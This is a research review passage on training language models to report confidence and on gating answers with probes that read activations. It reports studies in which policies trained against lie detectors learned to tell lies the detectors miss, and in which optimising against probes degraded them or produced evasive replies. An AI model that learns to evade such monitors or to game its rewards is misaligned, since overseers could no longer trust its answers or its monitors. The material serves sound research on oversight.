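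Subtracting 0.04 from the score of each escalated answer has the same effect as adding 0.04 to the score of each answer that passes. Any flat bonus breaks the incentive to report confidence honestly, because a proper rule must offset the bonus for right answers with a penalty for wrong ones. By Chow's rule, a threshold of 80% requires a penalty four times the bonus. For example, a right answer that passes could gain 0.04 and a wrong one lose 0.16. At p = 0.65, reporting 0.8 would then score 0.37 on average, less than the 0.4225 for reporting 0.65.

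Guo and colleagues tested a reward with this structure, although they don't describe it in these terms. They trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure, but still give an answer. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. Using the marker therefore earns more on average when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%, and a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. The share of wrong answers that carried a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% across six datasets. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, partly because the model had often failed to finish with an answer before training. Since the model answers whether or not it uses the marker, it keeps learning from hard questions, which often stops under a reward for plain abstention.

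### Comparing confidence across questions

A reward can satisfy the theory and still produce confidence too coarse for a strict gate. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) found in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that RLCR models mostly used a few round values such as 0.8 and 0.9. A gate has to pass or withhold all answers with the same score together, so if 8% of the answers at the top value are wrong, no threshold can keep the error rate below 5%.

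Their method, CARE, computes part of the reward from a whole pool of answers. In the mathematics runs, each pool holds 384 answers, 32 to each of 12 questions. The program sorts the pool by confidence and finds the lowest threshold at which the error rate among passed answers stays within a limit, for example 5%. For a right answer, this part of the reward is the squared distance between its confidence and the threshold, positive if the confidence is above the threshold and negative if it is below. For a wrong answer, the signs are reversed. With a threshold of 0.5, a right answer stated at 0.7 gets a reward of 0.04. CARE repeats this for seven error limits from 0% to 25% and adds two rewards for using varied confidence values, along with the usual rewards for correctness and squared error.

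The table shows the largest share of answers that a gate could pass with at most 5% of them wrong.

| Method | Mathematics | Other tasks after mathematics training | HotpotQA | Other tasks after HotpotQA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate classifier | 33.6% | 1.5% | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| RLCR | 0.8% | 4.9% | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| CARE | 42.4% | 15.9% | 74.7% | 23.6% |

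These figures use the best threshold for the test questions, so a real gate, with a threshold chosen in advance, would do somewhat worse. Part of the gain also comes from finer scores. With the rewards for variety but no coverage reward, coverage on mathematics was 16.3%. The ranking improved too, with an AUROC on mathematics of 0.84 for CARE compared with 0.68 for RLCR. Results for a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, were less consistent. After HotpotQA training, CARE raised the model's coverage on HotpotQA from 0% to 58.2%, but coverage on other tasks fell from 7.8% to 5.0%.

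The tradeoff is that CARE makes stated confidence somewhat less honest. With the threshold held fixed, its coverage reward is highest when the model states 100% confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong, and 0% in any other. The rewards for variety keep the scores from clustering at these extremes. Since answers that are more likely to be right gain more from a high score, the combined reward is highest when they are ranked at the top, which is what a gate needs. But the scores can no longer be read as probabilities. Even after Rodriguez and Rohrbach rescaled the scores of both methods on labelled examples, CARE's calibration error was higher than RLCR's on mathematics (0.125 to 0.087) and on HotpotQA (0.080 to 0.019).

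They also warn that carelessly raising the weight of the coverage rewards can teach the model to give terrible answers with zero confidence, the same failure that the logarithmic score produced in the guessing game. Their final setting gave correctness five times the weight of all the coverage rewards combined.

Damani and colleagues graded the RLCR model's HotpotQA answers by exact string match and found 62.1% correct. Rodriguez and Rohrbach graded the same published model with another language model, which accepts differently worded answers, and found 86.1% correct. Confidence that is within 3 points of accuracy under exact match must understate accuracy under the language-model grader by more than 20 points. A scoring rule trains a model to predict whether the grader used in training will accept its answer, so the errors of a strict or careless grader carry over into the stated confidence.

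### Confidence for each sentence of a long answer

Choosing a grader is harder for long answers, which can mix true and false statements. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a factual answer, so that a gate could withhold single sentences. During GRPO training, a frozen copy of the original model compared each sentence with retrieved evidence and scored its factuality on the same scale. The reward was a logarithmic score for how closely the stated confidence matched the factuality score, plus a small bonus for factuality.

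They tested Llama 3 8B on WildHallu, a set of questions about people, places and things that users had mentioned to chatbots, with GPT-4o as the fact-checker. When the models rated sentences in a fixed text, calibration error was 0.152 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.025 after GRPO. When they wrote their own text, it was 0.151 after fine-tuning and 0.082 after GRPO. The comparison with fine-tuning slightly overstates GRPO's benefit, because the original model's error on the fixed text was only 0.060. But the original model's ratings barely tracked factuality (a rank correlation of 0.09), and GRPO raised the correlation to 0.57. This is useful progress on calibration, and measuring agreement among samples instead would take about 20 times as much computing time.

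In principle, this reward has the same flaw that ruined accuracy in the guessing game. Under the published formula, a sentence that is certainly false earns about 31.6 points when the model states zero confidence, while a sentence with an even chance of being true earns about 27.7 when the model states 50% confidence. The factuality bonus is at most 1.5 points, too small to close the gap. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that length, factuality and variety of wording stayed close to those of the untrained model, and a check of 100 answers found no repeated or copied text. The KL penalty and the single pass through the data may have helped. A longer run without the penalty would better test whether the flaw matters.

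### Matching an internal signal

All the rewards so far require judging whether an answer is true. *Direct Confidence Alignment*, by Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), avoids this by training a model's stated confidence to match its token probability. For each multiple-choice question, the program copies the model's reply and replaces the stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option. DPO then trains the model to prefer the copy to the original.

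| Model | Average gap before | Average gap after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 points | 5.0 points | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 points | 48.9 points | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 points | 44.0 points | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The method failed to achieve its aim in two of the three models. In Gemma, both kinds of confidence were already mostly between 90% and 100%, and the researchers suspect that part of the improvement came from confidence collapsing towards high values. Mistral also became less accurate on all four question sets, falling from 32.8% to 21.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

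Even if the training had fully succeeded, it would only have made stated confidence match the token probability. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and gives its chosen answer a token probability of 95% every time. If its stated confidence also becomes 95%, the two signals match, but calibration error is 0.35 and AUROC is 0.5. Nothing in the training data distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so training can't correct a confident error that the token probability shares. At best, stated confidence becomes as informative as the token probability. This could still be worth having where the token probability is clearly the better signal, as it was for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. But a developer with access to the token probabilities could use them directly in the gate. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is most useful when those probabilities are already well calibrated.

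### A failed attempt to distil repeated sampling

Repeated sampling gives information that a single reply lacks, and a model might learn to express it as one stated confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a test of this, which is rare in this field. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers determined a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the model to give its most common answer along with the target confidence.

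Training used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly every example of low confidence, so the model could fit the data by stating 95% for everything. A confidence gate that selects training data would cause the same problem if the examples included a stated confidence, because it would discard the answers that teach the model when to sound unsure.

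In an unplanned exploratory run, Cacioli then repeated the training on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 in a control run with the same targets shuffled among the questions, so the improvement depended on the content of the targets and not on practice with the format. Accuracy fell almost exactly as before, to 49.7%, which suggests that the false answers in the data were not the main cause of the loss.

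The model now stated either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. A gate could separate better answers from worse ones, but it would have only one useful threshold, and more than a fifth of the answers it passed would be wrong. The targets caused much of this, because the model had got 85% of the training questions right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

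Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own samples, but counting the correct samples requires an answer key. Targets based on agreement alone would have given 95% to a question on which all ten samples made the same mistake. The successful run is therefore evidence for training on correctness, not for training on agreement. The run also didn't recover everything the original model's activations contained. A linear probe fitted to those activations, without changing the model, had an AUROC of 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at a middle one.

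## What happens when a detector reading the model's activations shapes the reward?

The success of Cacioli's probe is a reason to consider basing the reward on a model's activations instead of its stated confidence. Researchers have tried this with detectors for lies, toxic language and hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Lie and toxicity detectors are not confidence gates. A lie detector looks for answers that contradict information the model has, so it may miss an honest mistake, and a toxicity detector doesn't measure correctness. But in each case a threshold on an internal signal affects what training rewards, so a lie that the detector misses has the same role as a confident error.

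### A detector that decides who reviews an answer

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) consider a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Expensive expert reviewers recognise lies and prefer the truth, while cheap reviewers prefer a lie if nobody points it out. The experts review the replies that the detector flags, and the cheap reviewers review the rest.

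The experiment used about 65,000 invented conversations. Each one contains some facts and a question for the model, along with one truthful reply and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The detector was a logistic regression trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations from 5% of the conversations.

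A formula replaced the reviewers, assigning 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 point to a truthful reply and −1 to a detected lie. It then chose the preferred reply in each pair at random, with better odds for the one with more points. An undetected lie was preferred to a truthful reply about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12%. DPO trained directly on the resulting pairs, while GRPO used a reward model trained on them. The detector was used only for labelling, and it read the original model's activations, not the policy's.

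Cundy and Gleave use an example to show why a developer might want such a system. A tenth of 120,000 replies are lies, and the budget allows 18,000 expert checks. Random checks would catch 15% of the lies, so a lie would earn 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 = 1.55 points on average, more than the truth. (They give 1.475, but their formula yields 1.55.) The developer could instead use 3,000 of the checks to train a detector that catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the truthful replies. The other 15,000 checks would cover everything the detector flags, and a lie would then earn −0.4 points on average.

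### Why a sensitive detector can still reward lying

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, and the model lies without regard to the detector, a lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average. This exceeds the 1 point for the truth only when t is below one third. By this reckoning, even a mediocre detector should make honesty the better policy.

The GRPO policies, by contrast, lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector's true-positive rate was below about 70%. (Some passages in the paper put this threshold at 60% or 75%.) One policy trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93 of 100 sampled answers, compared with 8 of 100 for a policy trained with a detector that caught 95%.

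The calculation fails because the true-positive rate is measured on the lies in the dataset, while training makes the policy favour whichever lies earn the most. Suppose the detector catches 90% of one kind of lie, which makes up three quarters of the lies in the data, and 10% of a second kind, which makes up the rest. Its overall true-positive rate is 70%, and a lie chosen at random earns −0.1 on average. But lies of the second kind earn 1.7 on average, so a policy that tells only those earns more than an honest one.

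The gate in the example of 1,000 answers is about as sensitive, since it withholds 70% of the wrong answers (280 of 400). That figure, too, describes errors the model made before training. A reward for passing the gate would favour errors like the 120 that got through as much as it favours right answers. The incentive to produce errors should be weaker than in the lie experiment, where a successful lie earned twice the reward of the truth. But if such errors are easier for the model to produce than right answers, training would still make them more common.

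The choice of threshold mattered as much as the quality of the detector, which had an AUROC of 0.993. The detector caught about 68% of lies when set to wrongly flag 0.1% of truthful replies, and about 91% when set to wrongly flag 1%. The same detector could therefore lead to a mostly deceptive or a mostly honest policy, depending on how many false alarms the developer would accept.

### What kept some policies honest

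Even when the detector caught 95% of lies, an undetected lie earned 2 points, so the policy that maximises the reward would still lie. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had too few examples to learn which lies would succeed. Of the 58,500 conversations used for labelling, about 2,900 would contain an undetected lie at a true-positive rate of 95%, compared with about 17,600 at 70%.

They tested this with a second reward model that learned from the exact points instead of the noisy preferences. It was better at recognising undetected lies. Policies trained on it became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. This result supports the explanation, although Cundy and Gleave doubt that it accounts for the whole effect. The result also means the honesty of these policies depended partly on a weakness in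 the reward model, which more data or a better model might remove.

DPO was much less sensitive to the detector. Its policies lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic true-positive rates. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the DPO policy lied in 15 of 100 answers. A policy that lied as often as the labels preferred lies would have lied in about 23, so the DPO policy had apparently learned little about which lies would succeed.

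Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. With GRPO, the policy can discover which of its own lies succeed, whereas DPO trains only on stored replies. This is plausible, but the methods also differed in other ways. For example, only GRPO used a reward model. The experiment therefore supports DPO as a whole more than it supports limited exploration as the cause.

The KL penalty also had a large effect on GRPO when the detector caught about 70% of lies. When the penalty's strength, β, was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and they became increasingly formulaic. As β rose, the share of lies fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference, and it had no clear effect on DPO.

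The penalty works here because the reference model was mostly honest. An undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, so, as with majority votes, the optimal policy's odds of telling such a lie rather than the truth are e^(1/β) times the reference model's. If the reference model tells such a lie 2% of the time, the optimal policy does so about 5% of the time at β = 1, but more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1. Actual runs stop short of the optimum. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers could use a penalty this strong on the largest models, since training reasoning models relies on smaller and smaller values of β.

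Training didn't make the detector useless, even in the worst cases. Nearly all the answers from the policy whose answers were 93% lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught these but also raised more false alarms.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

A stronger model might be better at exploiting the reward, but its activations might also be easier to read. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the data, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was similar for Qwen with a sensitive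 detector and noisier with a less sensitive one.

The direction is encouraging, but 14% is still a lot. If the largest model's lies had resembled those in the dataset, at most 1% of its answers could have been undetected lies. So even a detector that looks almost perfect before training can be a poor guide to how many lies it will miss afterwards.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that the detector's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. At a true-positive rate of 90%, a detector trained on the same kind of conversation wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful replies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9% from the largest Qwen model. Detectors trained on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. A detector trained on text by other models also did poorly on an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, flagging more than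 half of the truthful ones at high true-positive rates.

When an expert reviews every flagged reply, false alarms mainly add to the expert's work. In a cheaper version of the system, which gives −1 to every flagged reply without review, they produce wrong rewards. This version is closer to a confidence gate that acts on its own. It would save about 48,600 expert labels in Cundy and Gleave's main setting, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it produced about as few undetected lies as the full system when false alarms were rare. But in Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, lying increased again as the true-positive rate approached 100%, where the detector also flags many truthful replies. Making a gate stricter can therefore be counterproductive if nobody checks what it rejects.

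### A reward from hallucination probes

A hallucination detector is much closer to a confidence gate because it estimates whether a claim is true. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used such detectors to train Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. The model was given questions that called for long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography, and a typical answer contained about 64 checkable claims.

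One monitoring probe finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. If that probability is at least 70%, the system shows the claim to the model in a separate context. The model must then choose to maintain, correct or retract the claim and write a short passage that does so.

Two further probes supply the reward. One estimates the chance that a correction will succeed, and the other does the same for retractions. The model writes 32 passages for each flagged claim, and training favours those with above-average rewards.

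The researchers trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini used web searches to check about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and found 23% of them unsupported. It also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or retract claims. Using Gemini as the reward would have cost an estimated $344,000 or more for the first 300 training steps, whereas the probes cost about $3,800.

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The new model could change those activations, and so raise the reward, only by writing different text.

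The reward also had several safeguards. The original Gemma checked whether each passage was readable and specific, and an unreadable one earned −0.2. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and adjusted it during training to aim for 60% corrections and 40% retractions. Retraction is a form of abstention, and without these limits the model might have retracted by default, much as "I don't know" became the default answer under some fixed rewards. After 60 steps, the model successfully retracted 50% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught and corrected only 3%. By the end of training, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

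### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table shows how, using averages of their results for three random seeds.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without revisions | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with revisions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
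| After counting what the revisions repair and what they spoil | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from the trained model's ordinary answers. The largest share comes from the model making fewer false claims after a visible correction or retraction in its answer. The last 13 points come from the revisions themselves, for which the system picked the best of 32 attempts.

Much of this reduction doesn't require training. The original Gemma, with the same monitor and its own revisions inserted, had about 31% fewer hallucinations. Training and the selection of revisions account for the other 27 points. Fine-tuning Gemma on the labelled revisions, instead of using them to train reward probes, reduced hallucinations by 39% in total but didn't change the number in its ordinary answers, though the researchers evaluated only one such run.

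The drop in hallucinations didn't come from the model saying less. Without revisions, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. With revisions inserted, the number fell to about 59. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's, although accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

When asked to reconsider correct claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake, the original model maintained about 37% of them, but the trained model maintained practically none. Maintaining a claim earned no reward, and the reward probes had been trained only on claims that really were false, so the model learned to treat every flag as correct. This spoiled about one correct claim per answer, a loss that the 58% figure already takes into account. A developer who trains a model to reconsider whatever a confidence gate stops would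 have to include correct answers among the examples and reward the model for defending them.

### Did the probes still work after training?

Prasad and colleagues tested the monitoring probes on the trained model's own activations. Without inserted revisions, 88% of the monitor's flags were correct (precision), and the monitor caught 61% of the hallucinations (recall). With revisions inserted, precision fell to 85% and recall to 56%.

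The counts for the original model imply a recall of 0.62 in both settings. Training therefore barely changed the monitor's recall on ordinary answers. Recall was lower when the answers contained revisions, perhaps because the remaining hallucinations were harder to detect.

In ordinary answers, the number of hallucinations the monitor missed fell from about 6.6 to 6.2 per answer, while the number it caught fell from 10.9 to 9.6. The missed count is more informative because it would have risen if the model had learned to hallucinate in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Its fall is good evidence that the improvement was real, at least by Gemini's standards.

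The test was harder for the reward probes because training had optimised against them directly. The researchers used the probes to pick the best of 32 revisions, applying them to either the original model's activations or the trained model's. The chosen revisions resolved 55.5% of the caught hallucinations when the probes read the original model's activations and 55.3% when they read the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the probes rank revisions equally well on either model's activations.

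But the test had little room to show a difference. A single revision with no selection succeeded 52% of the time, so even a useless probe would have lowered the success rate by only a few points. The trained model had also changed little, with an average KL divergence from the original of less than 0.02 per token in the claims the researchers compared. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a similar case. In a preliminary run, a probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002 after reinforcement learning, but the models' activations were almost identical to those of the base models. The paper leaves these results out of its main findings because testing a probe on a model that has barely changed doesn't show whether the probe would still work after larger changes.

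Another weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini wrongly rejects some kind of true claim, the probes can learn the same mistake, the model can learn to avoid such claims, and the evaluation will count this as fewer hallucinations. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often Gemini was wrong. An evaluation by people or by a different model would have been more convincing.

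The experiment provides stronger evidence for using probes rather than the model's own written judgments. The researchers drew 256 revisions per hallucination from the original Gemma, without further training. A single revision resolved 17% of the hallucinations caught. Choosing among revisions with the probes raised this to 34%, while choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 raised it to 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made it hallucinate more. A probe trained on outside labels can evidently extract information from the activations that is missing from the model's stated scores.

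### Toxicity probes in DPO and fine-tuning

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. They used probes with two training methods that treat the probe's signal very differently. Each probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations. They trained it on 500 of the model's replies, which a separate text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

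For DPO, the original model wrote five replies to each comment. The reply with the lowest toxicity score was the preferred one, and the reply with the highest score was the rejected one. The scores came from a single probe in one version, the average of ten probes in another, and the text classifier in a third.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the toxic comments, as it might if a developer trained it on unfiltered text from the internet. The loss included a penalty equal to the probe's estimate of the probability that the activations were toxic. The probe was frozen, but it read the activations of the model being trained, and the gradient passed through the probe into those activations.

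| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, unused probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

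Before training, 22–23% of replies were toxic. DPO clearly reduced this share. Fine-tuning on toxic data raised it, and the penalty made little difference to that increase. The researchers trained the unused probes on separate data and kept them out of the model's training. They fitted the retrained probes to the final model's activations.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that DPO preserves detectability better than fine-tuning. They attribute this to DPO having to distinguish preferred from rejected replies, which favors keeping the features that the probes read. In fine-tuning, the gradient can lower a probe's score directly by changing those features.

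The explanation for fine-tuning makes sense, and the AUROC of the single training probe fell from 0.974 to 0.942. The explanation for DPO is less convincing. DPO uses only the text of each pair, so the model has no access to the probe's features whether a probe or a classifier chose the pairs. A simpler explanation is that the probe scored stored replies before training began, so DPO could not directly change the scores.

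The table also supports a narrower claim than theirs, that with DPO, probes clearly preserved detectability better than the text classifier did. But the unused and retrained probes did at least as well after fine-tuning with one probe as after DPO with one probe. All the results come from a single run of a small model, and the toxicity rates come from only 100 prompts, so differences of 3 or 4 points could be due to chance.

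Retraining the probes recovered the detection performance lost to the fine-tuning penalty. New probes reached an AUROC of 0.973 after training against one probe and 0.957 after training against ten, compared with 0.958 without a penalty. Toxicity was still easy to read from the activations, but in a slightly different direction. Wehner and Fritz say the penalty seems mostly to have lowered all the scores while keeping their order, in which case a new threshold would restore much of the old probe's accuracy. After classifier-based DPO, retrained probes reached an AUROC of only 0.770, so training can make a property harder to read even when it doesn't use a probe.

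### Which activations should the detector read?

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also from Goodfire, explain why this choice matters. Let s be the probe's score for an answer, c(s) the penalty for that score, and π the probability that the model writes the answer. The gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

E[c(s) ∇ log π] + E[c′(s) ∇ s].

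The first part changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes the score of a given answer by altering the activations behind it. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, s doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so the second part is zero. A developer can also let the probe read the model being trained but block the gradient through the score. This removes the second part from each update, but the activations can still drift between updates and change the scores.

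Two recent studies seem to disagree about frozen probes, which stay fixed while the model trains. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested probes for harmful content and dishonesty, with the gradient passing through the probe's score. With frozen harmfulness probes, the training loss fell to zero but the model remained harmful. Refitting the probes after every update worked much better. With refitting, the honesty of Qwen3-14B on 100 test prompts rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type. Probes fitted from scratch to the final model still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

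Fel and colleagues revisited the harmfulness experiment and found that a frozen detector produced less harmful models than updated detectors did at the same level of usefulness, and that harmfulness remained easier to detect afterwards. The two studies' results are compatible because Fel and colleagues' detector read a frozen copy of the initial model, whereas the fixed probes in the other study read activations that training was changing. A fixed probe is unreliable when the gradient can alter the activations it reads, and either refitting the probe or freezing the model it reads can help.

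A low score from a probe also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In the harmfulness experiments with updated probes, the models almost never refused openly, but they often gave harmless replies to a different question or produced disrupted text. This problem didn't occur in the honesty experiment. A developer who penalises a high predicted chance of error should expect a similar risk of empty or evasive answers, and would need a separate reward for useful ones.

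In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) subtract the score for an unwanted trait from an ordinary reward. One trait they tested was overconfidence, which they first deliberately introduced by altering 5% of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting the score reduced the share of overconfident replies. Another model judged how assured the replies sounded, so the result doesn't show that Llama's confidence matched its accuracy any better.

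*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a general objection to all these methods: optimising against an interpretability tool will eventually degrade it. Prasad and colleagues accept that the model might learn to exploit their probes if training ran longer than 360 steps. They deliberately kept the monitoring probes out of the reward, which leaves at least one detector that training doesn't target.

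Reading a frozen copy doesn't remove the danger either, since Intuitor collapsed when a frozen copy scored the replies for self-certainty. The probes in *Features as Rewards* had learned from Gemini's web searches to recognize successful corrections, whereas self-certainty had no such connection to the truth. That is probably the more important difference, but the reward in *Features as Rewards* also rejected passages that were too vague or too long, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. For a confidence gate, a probe trained on independently checked answers would be safer, but a reward for passing it would still need a penalty for errors, just as a bonus for passing a stated threshold does.

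## How can a developer tell whether the gate still works?

A developer needs to test the gate again after training, however carefully the reward was designed, because the old results came from a different model. The old threshold may now let through less reliable answers, or the confidence signal may no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. The model may also have changed which questions it answers, which alters what users get even if the signal is as good as before.

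The table shows how each failure could affect the example of 1,000 answers. Before training, the model has 80% confidence in 600 answers and 30% in the other 400. Both confidence levels are well calibrated, and the gate's threshold is 50%.

| After training | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Coverage of all questions | Wrong among passed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 480 | 120 | 60% | 20% | 0.75 |
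| Scores inflated | 600 | 400 | 100% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Ranking lost | 360 | 240 | 60% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 300 questions no longer answered | 240 | 60 | 30% | 20% | 0.75 |

If the scores are inflated, the two confidence levels rise to 95% and 60%, so every answer passes the gate. Comparing confidence with observed accuracy reveals the inflation, but AUROC doesn't change. If the ranking is lost, 60% of the answers are right at either confidence level, and AUROC falls to 0.50.

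In the last case, the model replies "I don't know" to 300 questions it used to answer with high confidence, 240 of them correctly. Calibration, AUROC and the error rate all look the same, but users get half as many right answers. The developer can see the loss only by measuring coverage and counting the questions the model itself declined as unanswered.

AUROC can also miss damage that matters for a strict gate, because it averages over the whole range of confidence. In the self-training experiment by Sumit and colleagues, AUROC barely changed while accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers fell by almost 7 percentage points. A developer should therefore also check the error rate at the coverage the product will use.

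### What rescaling can repair

Rescaling, or recalibration, converts each of the model's scores to the accuracy observed at that score on fresh labelled answers. It would turn the inflated scores of 95% and 60% back into 80% and 30%, and the threshold of 50% would work again. Raising the threshold to 75% would have the same effect on this gate, but rescaling also lets the scores serve as probabilities again, for instance in Chow's rule.

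Rescaling normally uses an increasing function, so it keeps the answers in the same order and can't restore a lost ranking. In the third row of the table, it would assign 60% to all 1,000 answers.

A more flexible function could help if, say, answers at 90% confidence were less accurate than those at 70%. But no function of the score alone can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score, so separating them requires another signal or more training.

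### A probe with an outdated cutoff

Bottman and Oblomkov give a clear example of a threshold that stopped working while the ranking still worked. Some of their models had come to call nearly every logic puzzle "derivable", whether or not the goal followed from the facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, they had fitted a linear probe to the original model's activations at the end of the prompt to tell whether the goal was derivable. The probe was 99% accurate on the easier puzzles. They then applied the same probe, without refitting it, to the trained models' activations.

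In all ten models that had collapsed on the easier puzzles, the frozen probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores had shifted relative to the original cutoff, which classified puzzles scoring above zero as derivable. In the collapsed models, derivable puzzles averaged +22 to +27 and underivable ones averaged +2 to +13, compared with −9 to −18 for underivable puzzles in models that ended honest. With that cutoff, the probe was right on only 51–73% of the puzzles and classified 55–98% of the underivable ones as derivable.

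After the collapse, a gate that passed every answer that agreed with this probe would have passed more than half of the bluffs in each of these models. A higher cutoff would have stopped most of them.

The researchers also refitted the probe to each trained model's activations, and the refitted probes were 97.5–98.8% accurate. Testing the frozen probe shows whether the developer's existing gate still works. A refitted probe can be accurate even if that gate has failed, because it tests only whether the information can still be read from the activations. Refitting can also recover more than a new cutoff can. In one model, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that it put about one pair of puzzles in twelve in the wrong order, yet a refitted probe was 97.5% accurate.

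The probe's test was easier than the one a gate in a training loop would face, because the reward didn't depend on the probe. The result also comes from one 3-billion-parameter model and artificial puzzles. On the harder puzzles, the original probe was only 90% accurate, and its AUROC in the six collapsed models was 0.90 to 0.95.

### When a refitted probe also fails

The model may still contain the information when a linear probe fails to find it. Fel and colleagues describe five levels of monitoring, each keeping less of the original probe. The developer first reuses the probe unchanged, then refits it, then tries a nonlinear probe on the same layer, then tries another layer. The fifth level is a separate model that reads the input or output, but its success isn't evidence of what the trained model represents.

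An experiment with an image classifier shows why the extra steps can matter. To keep the classifier from relying on the background to identify birds, the researchers edited one layer with LEACE, which removes a concept by making the average activations the same with and without it. At that layer, the original background probe then had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, because the activations had the same average but varied in different directions. Two layers later, linear probes worked again.

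LEACE is designed to defeat linear probes, so ordinary training is less likely to hide information this thoroughly. The same researchers also ran reinforcement-learning experiments on reward hacking. Letting the gradient pass through the probe's score made the original probe much less effective, but refitting a linear probe was enough to restore detection.

### Has the model improved or become choosier?

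When the model changes which questions it answers, its accuracy can appear to improve or its confidence signal can appear to get worse. Suppose the model in the example learns to decline 200 questions that it used to get wrong with low confidence. It gets no more questions right, but its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 75% because it now answers only 800. The gate passes the same answers as before, but AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.60 because the errors that were easiest to rank are gone.

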